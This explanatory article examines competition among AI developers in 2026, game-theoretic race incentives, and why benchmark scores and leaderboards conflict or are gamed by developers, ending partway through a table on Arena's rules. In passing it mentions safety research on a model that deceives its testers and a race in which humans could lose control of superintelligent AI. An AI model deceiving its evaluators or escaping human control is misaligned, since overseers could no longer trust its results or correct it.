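# Competitive pressure among AI developers when measures of progress are contested and shifting

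## What is at stake in being ahead, and how would a developer know?

Competitive pressure among AI developers is the loss that a company building AI models expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. Part of that loss is commercial, since customers, investors and skilled staff tend to go to whoever looks strongest, and part is political. For people who expect AI to outgrow human abilities, the largest part is that someone else might control a decisive technology. The companies have no agreed way to tell who is ahead. Test scores conflict and go out of date, terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) have no settled meaning, and companies often keep their strongest models in-house. Each developer therefore sets its pace according to beliefs about its rivals that can be wrong.

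### The developers and what rides on their position

The best-known developers at the end of 2026 are the American companies Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). The finance writer Pejic (2026) says in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that these three dominated the market for the most capable models until recently. Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok matter much less. In China, Moonshot and Alibaba follow closely. Gryc (2026) wrote in July, in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, that both had just launched models allegedly close to Anthropic's Fable 5. Both planned to publish the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a model.

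Money is the first thing at stake, because a developer must commit years ahead to the chips and electricity a frontier model needs. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion (an S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public). Present sales cannot cover bills of that size, so developers depend on investors, and being seen as ahead helps a developer raise the money it needs to be ahead. Anthropic raised $107 billion in November from its stock-market debut and a private sale of shares, while OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round. Pejic calls OpenAI's position a "down-round trap", because going public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it last sought in private would raise comparatively little and weaken its pitch to investors.

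That is one contributor's opinion, and OpenAI is far from broke. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cited a person familiar with the company's finances who said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), said in June that Anthropic had "pole position" but that a winner-take-all market was unlikely. It expected most big investors to end up holding shares in all the leading companies, so that momentum would matter only "at the margins".

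Customers can leave quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17 to harsh reviews from early testers. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the flagship version of GPT-6.2 then took 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Programmers can switch models there with very little effort, so the drop probably overstates how fast customers in general move. The number of paying ChatGPT users still passed 100 million in early December. But OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled near $50 billion, about 20% below its target. Forlini relays a report that GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. GPT-6.2 can't explain the whole stall, because revenue was flat for two months and the model was on sale for only the last two weeks of them.

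Falling prices are a harsher economic reason to stay ahead. Nicolas (2026) points out in *The moat is moot* that the price of any fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens (word fragments) of text from a model at the level of GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. A developer that stops improving its models therefore soon has little to sell. Nicolas concludes that what matters is who stays ahead, rather than whether any one model gives a lasting advantage.

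Staff also move between developers. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and of xAI among Anthropic's recruits, along with Microsoft's president of AI platform. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," Amodei said. He also wants recruits who care about more than money, which suggests that a developer can compete for staff on its reputation as well as on its lead.

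Political influence is the least dependable reward of being ahead. President Trump has written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", but in February 2026 he said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two are still in court. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's strong position did not win it the government's favor, though it may have helped the company withstand the consequences of refusing.

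The last stake, being first to build AI far beyond human ability, is much larger than the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a race, presumably between the United States and China, in which each side values being first so highly that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology rather than lag behind. This stake also has a commercial version. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the research that produces better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If such a loop works, a small lead at the right moment could widen by itself, and a few weeks would be worth far more than in an ordinary product market.

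### Words for position

People in the industry do not agree on what would count as winning. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists the possibilities: AGI, self-improving AI, talent, the best models, or just the models that score best on tests.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A **leaderboard** is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. A **milestone** is a named achievement that people take as a sign of progress, such as solving a famous mathematical problem or reaching AGI. The **frontier** consists of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A **gap** is the difference in capability between two developers, expressed in benchmark points, months, or the units of a mathematical model of a race.

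Most outsiders learn which developer is ahead from the developers' own announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Those announcements included 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. This gives readers little basis for comparing the companies, for reasons explained in the next section.

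### Pressure, and what speed costs

The pressure on a developer to avoid a delay can be measured by the delay's expected cost, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks a two-month delay carries a 30% chance of losing contracts worth $10 billion. The expected cost is then $3 billion. If a rumor that a rival is about to release something raises the developer's estimate to 60%, the expected cost doubles to $6 billion. This happens even if the rumor is false, because the rival's true position affects the pressure only through what the developer believes about it.

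It is more useful to define competitive pressure separately from its consequences. Pressure is a loss that a developer foresees, and cutting back on safety is one possible response to it. Many writers include the consequences in the definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as racing for advantage in a way that raises the risk of releasing unsafe systems.

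Cutting safety work is a tempting response because it competes with model development for resources. Chips running safety experiments are unavailable for training the next model, and a researcher studying why a model deceives its testers is not making it better at programming. Testing and security also take calendar time. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where it also told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. Developers also have a large financial incentive to move fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies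 will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and frontier developers must outpace each other to earn a profit on that spending.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists earlier deployment and less evaluation among the effects of expectations about competitors, but adds that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability and the commercial value of a reliable product can give developers reasons to keep their systems safe. One expert in the 272-person study similarly said that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash that would follow.

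### A game with two developers

A simple game from game theory shows why beliefs matter so much. Two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between being *careful* (spending the time and chips that safety work needs) and being *fast*. In each cell below, the first number is Developer A's payoff and the second is Developer B's. The numbers are made up, and only their order and rough size matter.

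| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers are careful, they share the market and run a low risk of disaster. If both are fast, neither gains on the other and both face a higher risk. If only one is fast, it wins customers but is exposed to the danger it creates. The careful developer loses those customers and is still exposed to an accident by its rival, which is the worst of the four outcomes.

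A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria. If both developers are careful and one switches to fast, its payoff drops from 4 to 3. If both are fast and one switches to careful, its payoff drops from 2 to 0. Either outcome therefore persists once reached, although both developers prefer the one in which both are careful.

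A's better choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B being careful. Being careful earns A an average of 4*p*, and being fast earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so careful is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. If A is 80% confident that B will be careful, being careful has the higher average (3.2 against 2.8). At 50%, being fast does (2.5 against 2), even if B was in fact going to be careful.

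A developer's choice depends on its beliefs about its own position as well as its rival's intentions. Suppose A thinks it has a comfortable lead, so that being careful while B is fast would lose it some customers but not most of them. If A's payoff in that case is 1 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same, A needs to be only one-half confident that B will be careful, down from two-thirds, to choose being careful itself. A developer that thinks it is behind, or cannot tell, cannot count on keeping most of its customers if it is careful while its rival is fast.

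All this depends on the payoff for being fast alone. If it rises from 3 to 5, being fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round A's estimate of B has no effect on A's choice. Whether real developers face the first game or the second is one of the main disagreements among people who write about AI races. Anthropic seems to act more like a player of the first game. Amodei argued in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a refusal to do most of this unless the whole industry does. This is weak evidence, though, because a company in the second game would have every reason to talk the same way.

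Real developers also choose repeatedly and have more than two options. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed, from a full pause to a full sprint, at every moment. A later section discusses this and other formal models.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer that wants to estimate its rival's position can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different cure.

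**Noisy measures** are scores that track the right thing imprecisely. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) showed the two companies tied at 174 on a score of model ability in late November 2026. If that score has a margin of error of even a few points, either company could have a modest lead. More tasks and repeated runs would reduce the uncertainty.

More precision does not help with **contested measures**, because people disagree about what counts. Parekh compared model scores, revenue, valuations and computing commitments, and called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic also called it a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and Google, citing their access to capital and Google's ownership of everything from chips to smartphones. Neither writer had misread a number, and a Google executive and an OpenAI executive could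 accept every figure in both articles and still each conclude that the other company was behind.

**Hidden capability** means that the strongest model is not public, so even a perfect test of released products would miss it. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell. Each company knows its own hidden model but must guess at the other's. If it compares its best internal model with its rival's public one, it will think it is further ahead than it is. If it allows for a hidden model, it may overestimate its rival, and in the game above that is enough to make it go fast even when the rival was ready to be careful.

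## Why do measures of AI progress disagree and go out of date?

A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the software around the model and the answer key, so it can change even when the model stays the same. Benchmarks also stop being useful, sometimes within months, because models come to answer nearly every question correctly or because the questions end up in training data. Several of these problems affect scores by more than the differences between the leading companies' scores.

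### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that their scores no longer show which is better. If two models get 196 and 198 questions right out of 200, the second may be far more capable, but the test has too few hard questions to show it.

Baack and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was one of the few benchmarks that developers widely used in 2025. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped it from its Intelligence Index because it considered the benchmark saturated. This makes companies hard to compare, because by the time a benchmark is widely used, the best models may score too high on it to be told apart.

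The ARC-AGI puzzles are also going out of date, although the researcher François Chollet designed them to test how a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though only with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

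Testers can restore some separation between models' scores by removing easy questions. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems, and seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. In October, Artificial Analysis began scoring models only on the other 40. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on those and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solve the 30 easy problems, their scores on the full set are 84% and 78%, a gap of about 6 points. The gap between two companies' scores therefore depends heavily on how many easy questions the testers keep.

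SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. By February 2026, according to the website Brain Drip, Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 80.9% and an open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, had 80.2%. The difference is three or four problems, too few to rank the models. The October version of Artificial Analysis's index measures coding with newer tests, including FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. The best open-weight model scored 28% on that test, and the leader scored 46%. The two comparisons involve different models and months, but anyone looking only at SWE-bench Verified would have thought that open-weight models had nearly caught up at programming.

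### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions, as Baack and colleagues point out, so a developer can take them in by accident along with the rest of the web. (A later section deals with developers who chase scores on purpose.)

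One way to look for the effect of contamination is to compare public tests with private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Contamination would produce this pattern if it raised the scores of open models more, but so would a difference in subject matter between the two groups of tests. The analysis also rests on only about 110 data points.

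Testers increasingly keep their questions secret. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index. But secrecy only helps if no competitor has a copy. OpenAI paid for 300 questions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, says that OpenAI owns those questions and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions, but it gives rivals reason to question whether it contributed to a high OpenAI score.

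### Wrong answer keys

Epoch AI also found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and released a second version on June 12, 2026. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which left 338. The benchmark's mathematicians had vetted the original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve.

Epoch AI had badly underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. Before the audit, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. To be conservative, it allowed for 10% when it estimated that about 20% of the benchmark was beyond the models of the time. The true error rate was four times that allowance, so some of the problems that looked too hard for AI may have had the wrong answer on file.

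Correcting errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. This makes sense because a wrong answer key usually makes every model lose the same point. Errors therefore distort claims about how close AI is to expert mathematicians more than claims about which company leads. They matter more as scores approach the maximum, because most of the questions still unsolved may be faulty, and a saturated test can look as if it still has room for improvement. This is harder to detect in private tests because fewer outsiders can check the answers.

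### The harness

A harness is the software, tools and prompts around a model during a test. On a long task, it determines how much the model can remember of what it has already tried. The best-known dispute about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, whose standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this setup badly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI turned on one setting that retains the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long history to fit the model's context window. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

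The effect was just as large for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapted harness. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted, and 100% with the adapted one. So between September and November, OpenAI's score rose by almost 8 points with the standard harness and by a tenth of a point with the adapted one.

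OpenAI reasonably argues that a test should let a model use the memory that customers get. But a common harness is better for comparing companies, because a score from a custom setup also reflects how much work the company's engineers put into the setup. Even a common harness may suit one company's models more than another's.

How much computation a model may use on each task matters as much. In Artificial Analysis's October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest. That 23-point gap is almost three times the lead that Opus 5.5 has at its highest setting over Google's best model, which scores 50. The effort setting can also change the order of the companies. At its highest setting, Opus 5.5 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points but costs $10.04 per task, compared with $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task and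 trails GPT-6.1 Sol by 20 points.

### Sampling error

The questions on a test are a sample of all those its makers could have asked, so luck plays a part in every score. Suppose two models take a test of 200 questions and score 78% and 80%. A score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.9 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. The difference is only 2 points, so luck could easily explain it. Each model would have to answer about 3,300 questions to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1 point.

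Paired testing reduces the uncertainty by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one question at a time. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores. Suppose there are 20 of these, and the second model is right on 12 and the first on 8. The standard error of the difference is then about √20/200, or 2.2 points. If the models' answers were independent, they would disagree on about 66 questions, and the standard error would be √66/200, the 4 points of the first calculation. Pairing therefore nearly halves the uncertainty, and at this rate of disagreement about 1,000 paired questions would give the same precision as 3,300 unpaired ones. With 200 questions, the 2-point lead is still within one standard error.

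Real tests are probably noisier than these formulas suggest. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that some questions are related. A model that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right than its overall ability would predict. Two hundred related questions therefore provide less information than 200 unrelated ones.

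Many of the newest tests are also small. On the 40 CritPt problems, OpenAI's two best models are 3 points apart, or about one problem. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, has 70 tasks, and first and third place are three or four tasks apart. Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but not the effect of which tasks happen to be on the test.

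### Choosing and weighting the tasks

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, which limits the damage from any single bad test, but someone still has to choose the tests and how much each one counts. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 in October 2026, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. (Moonshot had announced the model but not yet published its weights.) The new index contained different tests and gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each.

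Three tests account for most of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5 led by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a hard general exam with a weight of 10%, by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, with a weight of 15%, and by 16 on CritPt, with a weight of 10%. Weighted, these differences add up to about 8.5 points. An index that left out these three tests and scaled up the weights of the others would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro only five or six points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and six models led at least one of the nine tests.

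Artificial Analysis had good reasons for its changes, since the new tests are harder and more of them are private. But any way of weighting the tests favors some models over others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and tested 15 open-weight models on them. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the model better at science was worse at art and sports. These were small models, and the leading ones may perform more evenly across subjects.

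Developers also choose which tasks to report results on. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI tries to avoid setting weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The method assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, between a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. It then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as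 long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The result still depends on which benchmarks people have built and run.

### How many months behind?

A gap in points means little to most people, so analysts often convert it into time. They take a model's score, find the first rival model that reached it, and count the days between them. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, these estimates also give a rough idea of the gap between Chinese and American companies.

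*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a single scale over time. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the gap between open-weight and closed models over 18 benchmarks. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) used data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Cybersecurity measures include an Epoch AI index, reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates, including one from a test about assembling IKEA furniture.

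| Measure | Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Raschka | December | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | May | 4 months |
| Time horizon | Mozilla | September | 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | Dborin | June | just under 5 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | July | 4 months |
| Longer cyber exercises | AISI | July | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | Barry | October | 6–7 months |
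| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September | about 7 months |

The two AISI figures are for the same model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It matched a Claude model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises. The general indexes show a gap of three or four months, and most of the cybersecurity figures are larger. A company that looks at the general indexes will therefore think it has a smaller lead than one that looks at hacking ability. In May, Anthropic's Amodei gave a still larger figure, saying that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

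The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, when it can shrink suddenly, so trends are easy to misread. In June, Dborin drew a line through the gaps on Artificial Analysis's main index, which reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't trust the result because the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat throughout. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of three months.

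Converting points into months also requires an assumption about how fast the frontier moves. Open-weight models were 8 ECI points behind in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI equated with four months. At the frontier's average pace since late 2024, which Epoch estimated at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. The two figures are compatible if progress sped up, but the assumed pace affects how large the same 8-point gap appears.

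METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, hours of human work, and no maximum score. Mozilla put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Mozilla's analysis, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. But the measure is hard to maintain. To place a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR needs tasks that take people longer than 12 hours, and someone has to find out how long each one takes skilled people. If the collection has too few long tasks, the time horizon saturates like any other measure.

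Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen roughly linearly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both trends show the same progress on different vertical scales, and that neither shows how fast AI is actually improving. If that is right, a chart can't establish whether the gap between a leader and its rivals is growing, because the answer depends on the scale.

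All of the table's estimates leave out unreleased models, with which, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier.

### How much the rankings agree

Even so, benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as within the same field (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. This suggests that models differ mainly in a general capability, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test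 tend to do well on others. Correcting a benchmark also tends not to change the order much. When Artificial Analysis repaired its grading in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same, as they did after the FrontierMath audit.

The correlation between benchmarks is a good reason to trust coarse rankings of models, but a much weaker reason to trust fine ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will disagree about the order of roughly 23% of all pairs of models, mostly pairs with similar scores. Epoch AI also cautions that correlations are high on benchmarks whose results span several years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Agreement is probably lower among models released within a few months of each other.

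Epoch's margins of error limit how finely its index can rank models. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) has an ECI of 142.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) has 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) has 147.1. The 90% intervals of o1 and o3 don't overlap, so the index can distinguish these two models, released four months apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps with both. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much closer than these models in October 2026, at one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index. A general capability factor is evidence that both companies were ahead of every open-weight developer at the time, but it can't show which of the two led.

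## How do developers compete over the scores themselves?

A high place in a public ranking brings customers and press attention, so a developer can profit from a better score even if its model hasn't become more useful. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. People in the AI industry use the term "benchmaxxing" for efforts to raise a benchmark score without a matching gain in general ability.

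Some benchmaxxing is cheating, such as training a model on the test questions, which invalidates the test. But a developer can also raise its scores without cheating, by writing training material that resembles the questions or by finishing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Few leaderboards forbid these methods, and outsiders can rarely detect them.

### The best of 27 tries

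Researchers have studied score competition most closely on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores by giving each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, where the probability that *i* beats *j* is π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over a rival wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

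Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and make only the best one public. Between January and March 2025 they counted 10 such versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely.

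Choosing the best of many results raises a score even when all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. If the luck follows a bell curve, the highest of *n* results is on average

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

standard deviations above the true value, where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a result below *x*. This comes to 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. A developer with 27 equally good versions could therefore expect its best one to score about 22 points too high.

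Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operators disputed much of the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. The operators put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and say it disappears as new votes come in. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, so their figure is plausible. They are also right that the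 inflation shrinks. If a model enters the public ranking 22 points too high on 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, pooling all the votes reduces the error to about 7 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains, but they deserve less weight because they come from simulations. One part of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

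If the versions differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the variation from luck. The best of 27 versions would then score about 31 points above the average, and about half of that would be a true difference in how much visitors like the answers. The operators defend private testing on these grounds, saying in a statement quoted by the AI news site The Decoder that if it helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how closely the preferences of Arena's visitors match what other users need.

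### Practice material

Developers also receive the requests that visitors send to their models and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The shares differ partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the most-shown model from Reka, a small startup, peaked at 3.3%.

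LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the contests, and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the study counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source models, which it puts at 8.9%. Together the two groups have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Old requests are useful for training because requests recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from the site, using another AI model as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The Arena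 data did not improve results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment is not evidence about the real leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that figure comes from ordinary models, and the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on this kind of request. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can raise a narrow score without raising a broad one, though it gives little indication of how many leaderboard places a developer would gain.

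### Llama 4 and the new rules

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025), which was not the version people could download. LMArena said on April 8 that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025).

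LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

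Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to the leaderboard. A year later, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* fully followed one of them.

| Recommendation (2025) | Arena's rules (April 30, 2026) |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers see private scores and can withdraw a version |
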